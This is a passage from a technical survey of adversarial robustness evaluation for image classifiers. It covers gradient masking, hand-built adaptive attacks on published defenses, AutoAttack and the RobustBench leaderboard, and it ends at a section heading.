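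FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss $\ell$ that the gradient at the attack's last point $x^k$ predicts within the ball. Normally, a value near zero means that the attack has converged, and a large value means that it has stopped where the loss surface is jagged. But if the gradient is exactly zero, as in the saturated ballot classifiers, FOSC is also zero, so an attack that cannot move at all gets a perfect score.

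A raised indicator does not measure how far the reported robust accuracy is above the true value either. Pintor and colleagues examined six more recent defenses, and in all of them the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images. They call these evaluations unreliable. For one of the six, a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, the flagged attacks gave robust accuracies of 59% and 55% on 100 images. Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble gave 59.5% on the full test set, so it did not reveal a large error in the flagged results at ε = 8/255.

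The share of failed attacks that an indicator misses determines how far a tester can trust it when it flags nothing. Published figures tend to measure how often a flag is correct instead. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes a testing framework that screens models with FOSC and another quick measure before running attacks that need more computation, and reports that the screening correctly identifies masking in 92% of the configurations it flags. This figure leaves out the masked models that the screening did not flag. Counting those requires models whose adversarial examples the tester already knows, for instance because somebody planted them.

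## Attacks built by hand against published defenses

Researchers can expose an attack gap by attacking the same model again and breaking images that survived the first test. Three studies did this for a total of 32 published defenses. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses in 2018, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

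All three studies used adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues also require that the attack be designed after the defense is final. If the designers change their defense after the test, they need a new attack, much as a developer who has tuned a model on its test data needs new test data.

### How the studies chose their defenses

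Carlini and Wagner examined ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples, from the first seven papers that proposed such schemes. A detector flags an altered image so that the system can reject it, rather than trying to label it correctly. An attack therefore succeeds only if the image gets a wrong label and passes the detector.

Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They also included a paper that used a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality to characterize adversarial examples, although the paper did not propose it as a defense. Of the nine papers tested, only four had complete source code, and Carlini and colleagues later reported that rebuilding the defenses took five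 times as long as evaluating them.

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and they wanted to know whether these tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported results for all thirteen. "Nearly all" seems too high for this group, because they say in their own case notes that four of the papers had no adaptive evaluation.

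### What the new attacks left standing

Carlini and Wagner began with a strong standard attack that targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, often because the designers had tested them with weaker attacks. One detector that reads the network's inner layers caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

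They then attacked classifier and detector together. For one type of detector, they merged the two into a single network with an extra class that stands for "adversarial". If $Z_i(x)$ are the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes and $D(x)$ is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image, the merged network has the scores

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_i(x) & i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_j(x) & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

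$G$ predicts the extra class when the detector flags the image (provided the largest logit is positive) and an ordinary class when it doesn't. An ordinary attack on $G$ that targets a wrong ordinary class has to fool both the classifier and the detector to succeed. One detector had caught 98% of standard adversarial examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but this attack succeeded against it every time.

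Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average straight-line distance from each image to the adversarial example found. For that detector, the distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detector with the largest increase they describe on MNIST raised the distance to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the time it rated the adversarial example as more natural than the original.

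Some detectors relied on artifacts of a particular attack. One worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always zero and standard attacks change them. An attacker who knows this can leave the border pixels unchanged.

In the 2018 study, seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, mostly with the BPDA and EOT attacks already described. They broke the local-intrinsic-dimensionality detector without an adaptive attack, using high-confidence adversarial examples made against the classifier alone, which reduced accuracy to 5%.

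They could not refute the claims of the other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's method kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. A variant called cascade adversarial training was much weaker, keeping about 15% at ε = 0.015, where Mądry's method keeps over 70%. But its evaluation was accurate, because its designers had already run a strong attack and claimed no more than about 15%.

In 2020, eight of the thirteen defenses had accuracies that allow a direct comparison. These accuracies are for CIFAR-10, at ε of about 8/255 unless the table gives another value.

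| Defense | Idea | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keep only the strongest activations | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Train towards a fixed target point for each class | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | Train several networks to disagree on the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
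| EMPIR | Combine networks with low-precision arithmetic | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct them | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical training, with a separate classifier | Train one detector per class | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | Same, choosing the highest detector score | 55% | 37% |

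The last two rows are versions of one defense. Of the other five defenses, three combined classification with detection, and the new attacks left them with 1% accuracy or less. The fourth compressed images to protect against changes to a few pixels. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 pixels altered, but the new attack succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network. The fifth checked speech recordings and raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

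Ten of the thirteen defenses kept at most 5% accuracy or were about as easy to fool as an undefended model. The other three, Mixup inference, ME-Net and asymmetrical training, kept more accuracy.

The designers mostly accepted these results. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen groups, and the twelve that replied confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate. Replies in the 2018 study were more mixed. The image-quilting defense's designers pointed out that it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works, which may be true but concerns a different threat model.

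### Building an adaptive attack

Earlier papers usually described only the final, successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues also described their failed attempts, so that other testers could learn the method.

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out what the defense computes when it receives an image. The theory behind the training often doesn't matter.
2. Form a hypothesis about why the first attack failed. Odd results help, such as a weak attack that beats a strong one.
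3. Choose a simple loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success.
4. Choose an optimizer for that loss, normally PGD, or a gradient-free search if the gradients are poor.
5. Run the attack, examine the images that survive, revise the hypothesis and repeat.

Their attack on a generative classifier went through this cycle several times. The defense runs an image through three networks, combines four score terms for each class and rejects unusual results. More PGD steps and more random samples made no difference. Trying thousands of random perturbations worked surprisingly well, reducing accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The testers looked into this and found that the defense's own randomness made it mislabel unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

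They then compared the four score terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term reduced accuracy to under 5% before the detector rejected any inputs, and the detector caught only 10% to 20% of the attacks. They then tried to minimize the detector's statistic directly, but this failed. Finally, on CIFAR-10, they altered each image until its features at an inner layer matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and this worked every time.

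Such an image is called a feature adversary, and the idea works against many detectors. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the model classifies with either very low or very high confidence, so a detector can look for either extreme. If the attacker chooses an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimizes

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits, the altered image $x'$ ends up with ordinary confidence. Against a detector that compares logits with and without added noise, this attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught 17% of the images. With EOT added, it caught none. The designers had used EOT too, but with the ordinary PGD loss, which still produced overconfident images.

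Tramèr and colleagues sort their lessons into six themes under a general rule of simplicity. One theme is that an attack should cover the whole defense, including any preprocessing. Another, in tension with the first, is that it should concentrate on the parts that determine the outcome. A third is to change the objective when the obvious one is difficult to use, for example by targeting each wrong class in turn.

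The theme they treat as the deepest is consistency. A loss is consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The detectors-only version of asymmetrical training gives each class $i$ a score $h_i$ and outputs the class with the highest score. Its designers maximized $\max_{i\ne y}h_i(x')$, the best score among the wrong classes. But raising every score by the same amount, including that of the correct class, increases this loss and leaves the label unchanged. Even a perfect optimizer could therefore fail. The new attack used

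$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$$

for each wrong class $t$, which is positive exactly when class $t$ wins. Once it was, the attack raised $h_t$ further to avoid rejection for low confidence. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

The remaining themes are that a tester should try different kinds of search, including gradient-free ones, and that a defense that trains on its own adversarial examples needs a strong attack during training. ME-Net was probably trained against too weak an attack, as thermometer encoding was. Combined with adversarial training, it had 50% accuracy under its designers' attack and 32% under the new one, while adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%.

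### The 2019 checklist and the unlimited attack

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues gives much of the same advice to people who design defenses. Its most serious items are a precise threat model, an adaptive attack on the complete defense, the clean accuracy, released code and weights, and a curve of accuracy against ε. Other items apply only to some defenses. For example, someone testing a randomized defense should fix the randomness at one value and confirm that the attack then succeeds. Anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a model known to be weak, since an attack that never works will make every defense look strong.

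The checklist also discourages testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner included this test only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. They now regret not saying so explicitly and ask others not to cite their paper to support that threat model.

The check with an unlimited budget relies on pixel values running from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for all images of the other classes. With ten classes of equal size, true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the model gives every image the same label.

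The error-correcting-code defense paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. That figure alone implies an attack gap of about 30 points at that budget. The paper instead cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing it and changing the loss reduced accuracy to under 20% at ε = 0.031. Targeting each wrong class, with five random starts per class, reduced it to under 5%.

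An attack can pass every item on the list and still fail, and Carlini and colleagues call the list neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every item, and noted that Mądry's adversarial training failed to satisfy them all, though it was among the strongest defenses then known.

### Three cases

The ensemble-diversity defense had no component that should mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected the attack's settings. The designers had run many attacks, but PGD and two closely related attacks used only ten steps of size ε/10. Starting from the original image, a pixel value can reach the edge of the ball only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Two other attacks ran for 1,000 steps, which Tramèr and colleagues still considered rather few because those attacks also tune an internal setting as they run. Other hints were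 that the defense appeared more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, and that a version of PGD without a random start did better than PGD itself.

| Change to the attack, in order | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
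| That attack repeated | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already mislabels and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original image. It wasn't available when the designers published their defense.

At 250 steps, accuracy under PGD had levelled off at 10%, and further steps did not change it. For one image in ten, PGD had converged to a point that the model still classified correctly. The checklist's convergence test is whether doubling the steps improves the attack, so this attack would have passed even though the measured robust accuracy was still 10 points too high.

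Against k-Winners-Take-All, Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, but the loss jumped up and down without improving reliably. They plotted the loss near a test image and found small plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of a tenth of a percent. A gradient describes only the plateau it is computed on, so they averaged over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Pintor and colleagues later did the same with 2,000. Accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained network and from 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary one.

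The designers had regarded adversarial examples copied from a separately trained network as the strongest black-box test. But according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best copied attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The 0.16% result also means that the defense reduced robustness, since adversarial training alone would have done far better.

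Mixup inference shows that a large attack gap need not mean a model with no robustness. The defense blends the input with $K$ randomly chosen images $s_k$ and averages the resulting logits:

$$\hat z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

Each blend gives the input a weight of λ = 0.6, so a change of 8/255 in the input shrinks to 4.8/255. The underlying network was adversarially trained and had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending. With it, the designers measured 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% under their adaptive attack, which ran PGD several times and averaged the finished images. Averaging images from failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over fresh blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%.

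The designers' 57% was therefore at least 13 points too high, but most of the remaining accuracy probably reflects real robustness from adversarial training. The 1.4-point gap between 43.9% and 42.5% doesn't show that the blending helps, because both figures are upper bounds and the true difference could have either sign. Tramèr and colleagues also stopped the attack early because it took so much computation, and they thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the result.

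### Purifiers and ensembles since 2020

The pattern has continued with diffusion purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin, partly by disturbing the purifier's intermediate images as well as its final output. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed wrong gradients through the diffusion process and had tried only a single random purification. When they corrected both faults, the robustness of these defenses collapsed. It also collapsed for versions that take a majority vote over several purifications, so lucky random draws cannot fully explain the result.

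Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the new one stayed substantially more robust. The attack limits perceived difference rather than the change to each pixel, which is a different threat model, so the 0.0% results are not estimates of robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Kassis and colleagues developed the attack against earlier purifiers, and one designed for the new purifier might lower its accuracy further.

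*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking and much less robustness than the designers had claimed in a 2024 defense that had looked more convincing than most. The defense had high but plausible accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used fixed ensemble of attacks. Large perturbations of its inputs also produced recognizable pictures of other classes, which suggested that the gradients worked and that the model relied on features people can see, but gradients that work for large perturbations can still fail for small ones.

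Compression-based purification has held up better, at least in part. *Keep It Real* tested learned compressors that reconstruct each ImageNet photograph before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, was a clear case of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 79.18% under 400 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and 78.74% when random noise replaced its gradient, so the gradient had been useless to the attack. An attack that used a stand-in network on the backward pass cut accuracy to 0.02%.

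They had more trouble with compressors that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves in place of the exact texture of a tree. One of these, CRDR, had 62.02% clean accuracy on 5,000 images in its most realistic setting. Its accuracy under PGD depended heavily on the number of steps:

| PGD steps | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
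| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

*Keep It Real* attributes the remaining accuracy to realism rather than masking. This is plausible at 4/255, because the last doubling of the attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and the less realistic setting of the same compressor kept just 7.68%. But most of the paper's comparisons use ten steps, and at 8/255 the accuracy measured with ten steps is nearly four times the accuracy measured with 400. Putting the compressor in front of networks that were already robust lowered their accuracy in every case. The same researchers had earlier proposed repeated compression as a defense, and they now attribute most of its apparent robustness to masking.

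Designers of defenses now often publish their own adaptive tests, and the result can depend on a single setting. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) uses a detector to defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its adaptive attack maximizes the classification loss minus β times a penalty for triggering the detector. With the defense, accuracy under attack was 39.6% at β = 0, 27.2% at β = 0.1, and 34.7% at β = 1. Accuracy without the defense also rose, from 0.0% at β = 0 to 2.6% at β = 1, which confirms that the larger weight weakened the attack. A designer who tried only β = 1 would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.5 points, and another weight may make the attack stronger than β = 0.1 does.

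### How far these results generalize

None of the three studies used a random sample. The 2018 study came closest to a complete count, finding that seven of the nine eligible defenses at one conference relied on obfuscated gradients. The 2020 study chose its thirteen defenses for variety, so the failure of all thirteen evaluations doesn't show how often evaluations fail in general. Publication probably biases the samples further. If reviewers prefer high robust accuracy, then among defenses of equal true robustness, those with the weakest tests are most likely to be accepted. Published defenses may therefore have larger attack gaps than an ordinary model tested with the same care.

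Re-tests that fail to break a defense are also less likely to be published, and there are few re-tests overall. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses. Nicholas Carlini took part in all three studies, so the results partly reflect what one small group of experts could break.

Later summaries sometimes fail to distinguish between refuting a defense's claims and removing all of its robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the 2020 study as finding that all thirteen defenses could be broken. This is fair as a description of the published claims, but a reader could easily conclude that mixup inference had no robustness left.

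Accuracy under the final attack in each study is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. After reducing the accuracy of one version of asymmetrical training to 11% and the other to 37%, Tramèr and colleagues explained why they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further. The defense and their attack were both simple, the defense's behavior was easy to interpret, and doubling the steps to 200 with ten restarts removed only one more point. These reasons are sensible, but none is a proof. Extra steps had also stopped lowering the accuracy of ensemble diversity while a 10-point gap remained, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" later combined easily interpreted behavior with masked gradients.

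Other testers also cannot simply reuse the successful attacks on new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no free lunch" principle: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding a network's logits very finely stops plain PGD. They therefore treat tests with existing attacks, including adaptive attacks on earlier defenses, as only a sanity check, and doubt that any automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand.

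## Fixed attack ensembles run over many models

A hand-built attack needs an expert for every defense, and the result depends on the expert. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses the same settings for every model, so anyone can run it without making any choices, and one tester can compare dozens of models. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and one that uses no gradients.

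### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and no single size suits every model. Auto-PGD, or APGD, explores the ball with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Each iteration computes

$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\eta^k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x^k))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\alpha(z^{k+1}-x^k)+(1-\alpha)(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

where $f$ is the loss, $\eta^k$ the current step size and Π the projection into the ball. The point $z^{k+1}$ is where an ordinary PGD step would land. With α = 0.75, APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This extra term, called momentum, carries some of the earlier direction forward while the steps are still large.

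The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a single step can take a pixel value from one edge to the other. APGD then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The interval between checkpoints starts at 22 steps and shrinks by three each time, down to a minimum of six. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

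- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, it resumes from the best point found so far. For example, to keep its initial step size past step 22, it must have raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the last step has size ε/128.

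The number of iterations is the only setting left. A longer run stretches the whole schedule, so with 1,000 iterations APGD explores for 220 steps before the first review. The loss rises more slowly at the start than in a shorter run but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, on which a fixed step of 2ε did best. The average improvement was small, from 54.84% robust accuracy under the PGD version that most often did best to 54.00% under APGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the loss described next lowered APGD's average to 48.53%, so changing the loss reduced measured robust accuracy several times as much as changing the step-size schedule.

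### The difference of logits ratio loss

Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a model's logits are large. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this by dividing the model's margin by the spread of its own logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits (5, 3, 1), with the correct class first, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and becomes positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one.

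The Carlini-Wagner loss uses the same margin as DLR but without the division. It did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. DLR still needs useful gradients, so it can fail on a model whose output changes in sudden jumps.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which raises one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\frac{2\,(z_t-z_y)}{2z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}-z_{\pi_4}}$$

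The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack did better than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12.5 points. Some of this advantage may come from more computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five.

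### FAB, Square Attack and the reason for pooling

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the ball. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image and moves towards that boundary. The attack succeeds if the closest misclassified image it finds is within ε of the original. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes too. FAB uses gradients of the logits, so saturated probabilities don't affect it.

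Square Attack needs only the model's class scores. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats with smaller squares as the run goes on. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. An image that survives them all has been through 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy, 900 steps of APGD with targeted DLR, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

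Pooling is most useful when the attacks fail for different reasons. These are five of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, all at ε of about 8/255:

| Defense | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
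| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

On the model by Pang and colleagues in the top row, APGD with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48%, but the model has none. The attack failed even though it adjusts its own step size and had worked well elsewhere. On bilateral adversarial training, each attack left robust accuracy above 31%, but the attacks succeeded on partly different images, so pooling them lowered it by almost two more points. On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and pooling makes little difference.

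### Results on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but one model. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, about a quarter of the total, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The median reduction across their tables is 3.9 points.

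The exception was a model whose designers had run a form of PGD for 200 steps with 180 restarts. They reported 52.81% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000.

Some designers had tested only a subset of the images, so sampling error may explain part of a small difference, but it can't explain a difference of 30 points. The selection of models is a bigger limitation, because some designers didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply their models. The missing models may have been less robust than the rest, or just harder to reproduce.

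None of the four components would have been enough without the others:

| Component | Models on which it alone gave less than the published figure | Worst shortfall against the best component |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The 70 points for Square Attack exclude a model in the paper's appendix, on which Square Attack left 88.55% robust accuracy and targeted DLR left 0.01%. But Square Attack brought robust accuracy below the published figure on all nine MNIST models. One run of APGD with cross-entropy (the first row) did not lower robust accuracy below the published figure for 28 of the 49 models, so many designers had already run something at least as strong. Their attacks were often competent versions of PGD that shared PGD's weaknesses.

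AutoAttack sometimes matched the result of a hand-built attack automatically. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the ensemble-diversity defense to 0% robust accuracy through a series of changes to the attack, and AutoAttack also reduced it to 0.00%. The comparison isn't exact, because AutoAttack used a budget of ε = 0.02, twice as large as theirs.

Randomized models needed a modified ensemble. Croce and Hein averaged each APGD gradient over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that fresh noise often restores the correct label. All nine robust accuracies they reported for randomized models were lower than the published values, seven by more than 10 points. The modified ensemble reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 18.2% without adversarial training and 26.3% with it. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack had reduced it to 15% and 32%, respectively.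 The two groups may not have used identical networks, but the automatic attack was clearly not much weaker.

### What AutoAttack missed on k-Winners-Take-All

The most instructive failure among the 49 models is k-Winners-Take-All, whose jagged loss surface makes gradients nearly useless. FAB broke no image that the model had classified correctly, and Square Attack did most of the work. Two networks with this defense appear in the literature:

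| Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Designers' attacks | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Designers' attacks | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack | 0.16% |

AutoAttack removed 34 points of error from the DenseNet's published figure but left at least 11. The remaining error can't be calculated by subtracting 0.16% from 18.50%, because those results come from different networks. Still, both networks use the same activation function, so the hand-built attack would probably also reduce the DenseNet's accuracy to almost zero. If so, nearly all of the 18.5% accuracy measured with AutoAttack was attack gap.

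The 7.40% came from running an existing component of AutoAttack more times. An ensemble with a fixed budget can therefore greatly overestimate robust accuracy even when one of its attacks would succeed with more runs.

### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built a public leaderboard that ranks models using AutoAttack. They excluded three types of model for which they had no reliable standard test.

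Models whose gradients are generally zero need an attack such as BPDA, and someone has to choose a replacement function for each model. Randomized models even need a different definition of robust accuracy. Models that run an optimization loop for every input, as some purifiers do, usually need a specially designed loss.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. Its results come from ordinary deterministic networks, most of them adversarially trained, so they provide little evidence of how well AutoAttack would work on other kinds of defense.

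AutoAttack also has a warning, based on k-Winners-Take-All, that automates the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks. It flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 of 10,000 test images) after the gradient attacks have finished. When the paper came out, k-Winners-Take-All was the only flagged entry. The flag depends on Square Attack succeeding where gradient attacks fail, so a model that resists both can have many adversarial examples without triggering it.

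In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, none from after 2024. The top one, a very large network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% robust accuracy for Mądry's network.

The leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. These differ for 16 of the 98 models. For 11 of them, the difference is 0.13 points or less and comes from an additional targeted attack that the models' own designers ran. The other five differences range from 0.37 to 11.10 points, with the largest for k-Winners-Take-All. The lack of a difference for the remaining 82 models doesn't mean much by itself, because the leaderboard doesn't show how hard anyone tried to improve on AutoAttack for them.

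Most of the larger errors involve components added to an already robust network. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on both this leaderboard and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. Another defense adds a stable neural ODE, a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Added component | AutoAttack, original network | AutoAttack, with component | Further attack, with component |
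|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, and the attack on the neural ODE copied adversarial examples from the original network. In every row, the component appeared to add between one and five points, but the further attack brought the model below the original network's figure. All these numbers are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the components do harm, but there is no longer evidence that they help. An error of two or three points is small compared with the errors in the 2020 test, but only about three points separate first and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

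### Automatic search for stronger attacks

Later researchers tried to keep AutoAttack's convenience while fitting the attack to the model. Yao and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that chooses an attack for each defense by searching over combinations of attack algorithms, losses and changes to the network. This automates some of the trial and error of building an attack by hand, but the search can only find attacks that can be built from these components.

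Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, searched over starting points. Their attack picks a random weighting of the logits, moves the image to increase the weighted sum, and then runs PGD from there. They noticed that the successful weightings leaned in a direction that depended on the model, so after the first round the attack draws new weightings that lean the same way.

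It also stops attacking difficult images. At each restart it ranks the remaining images by loss and drops those with the lowest, and the share dropped rises from zero to 97%. The computation saved goes to images that seem closer to breaking. This lowers measured accuracy quickly for a given amount of computation, but dropped images still count as robust even though nobody has established that they are.

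Liu and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models, using about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. The average reduction was only 0.1 points, and the largest was 0.46. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that its BETA attack (2025) matches AutoAttack's robust accuracy without multiple restarts.

This close agreement is good evidence that AutoAttack is near the limit of what gradient attacks can do on ordinary adversarially trained networks. But the attacks all follow gradients of similar losses, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Talluri's summary is less reassuring, since it reports that an attack designed for imbalanced gradients does better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That count doesn't show how large the improvements are, though, and the attack by Liu and colleagues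 did better on every model by margins that hardly matter.

### Comparing the attacks themselves

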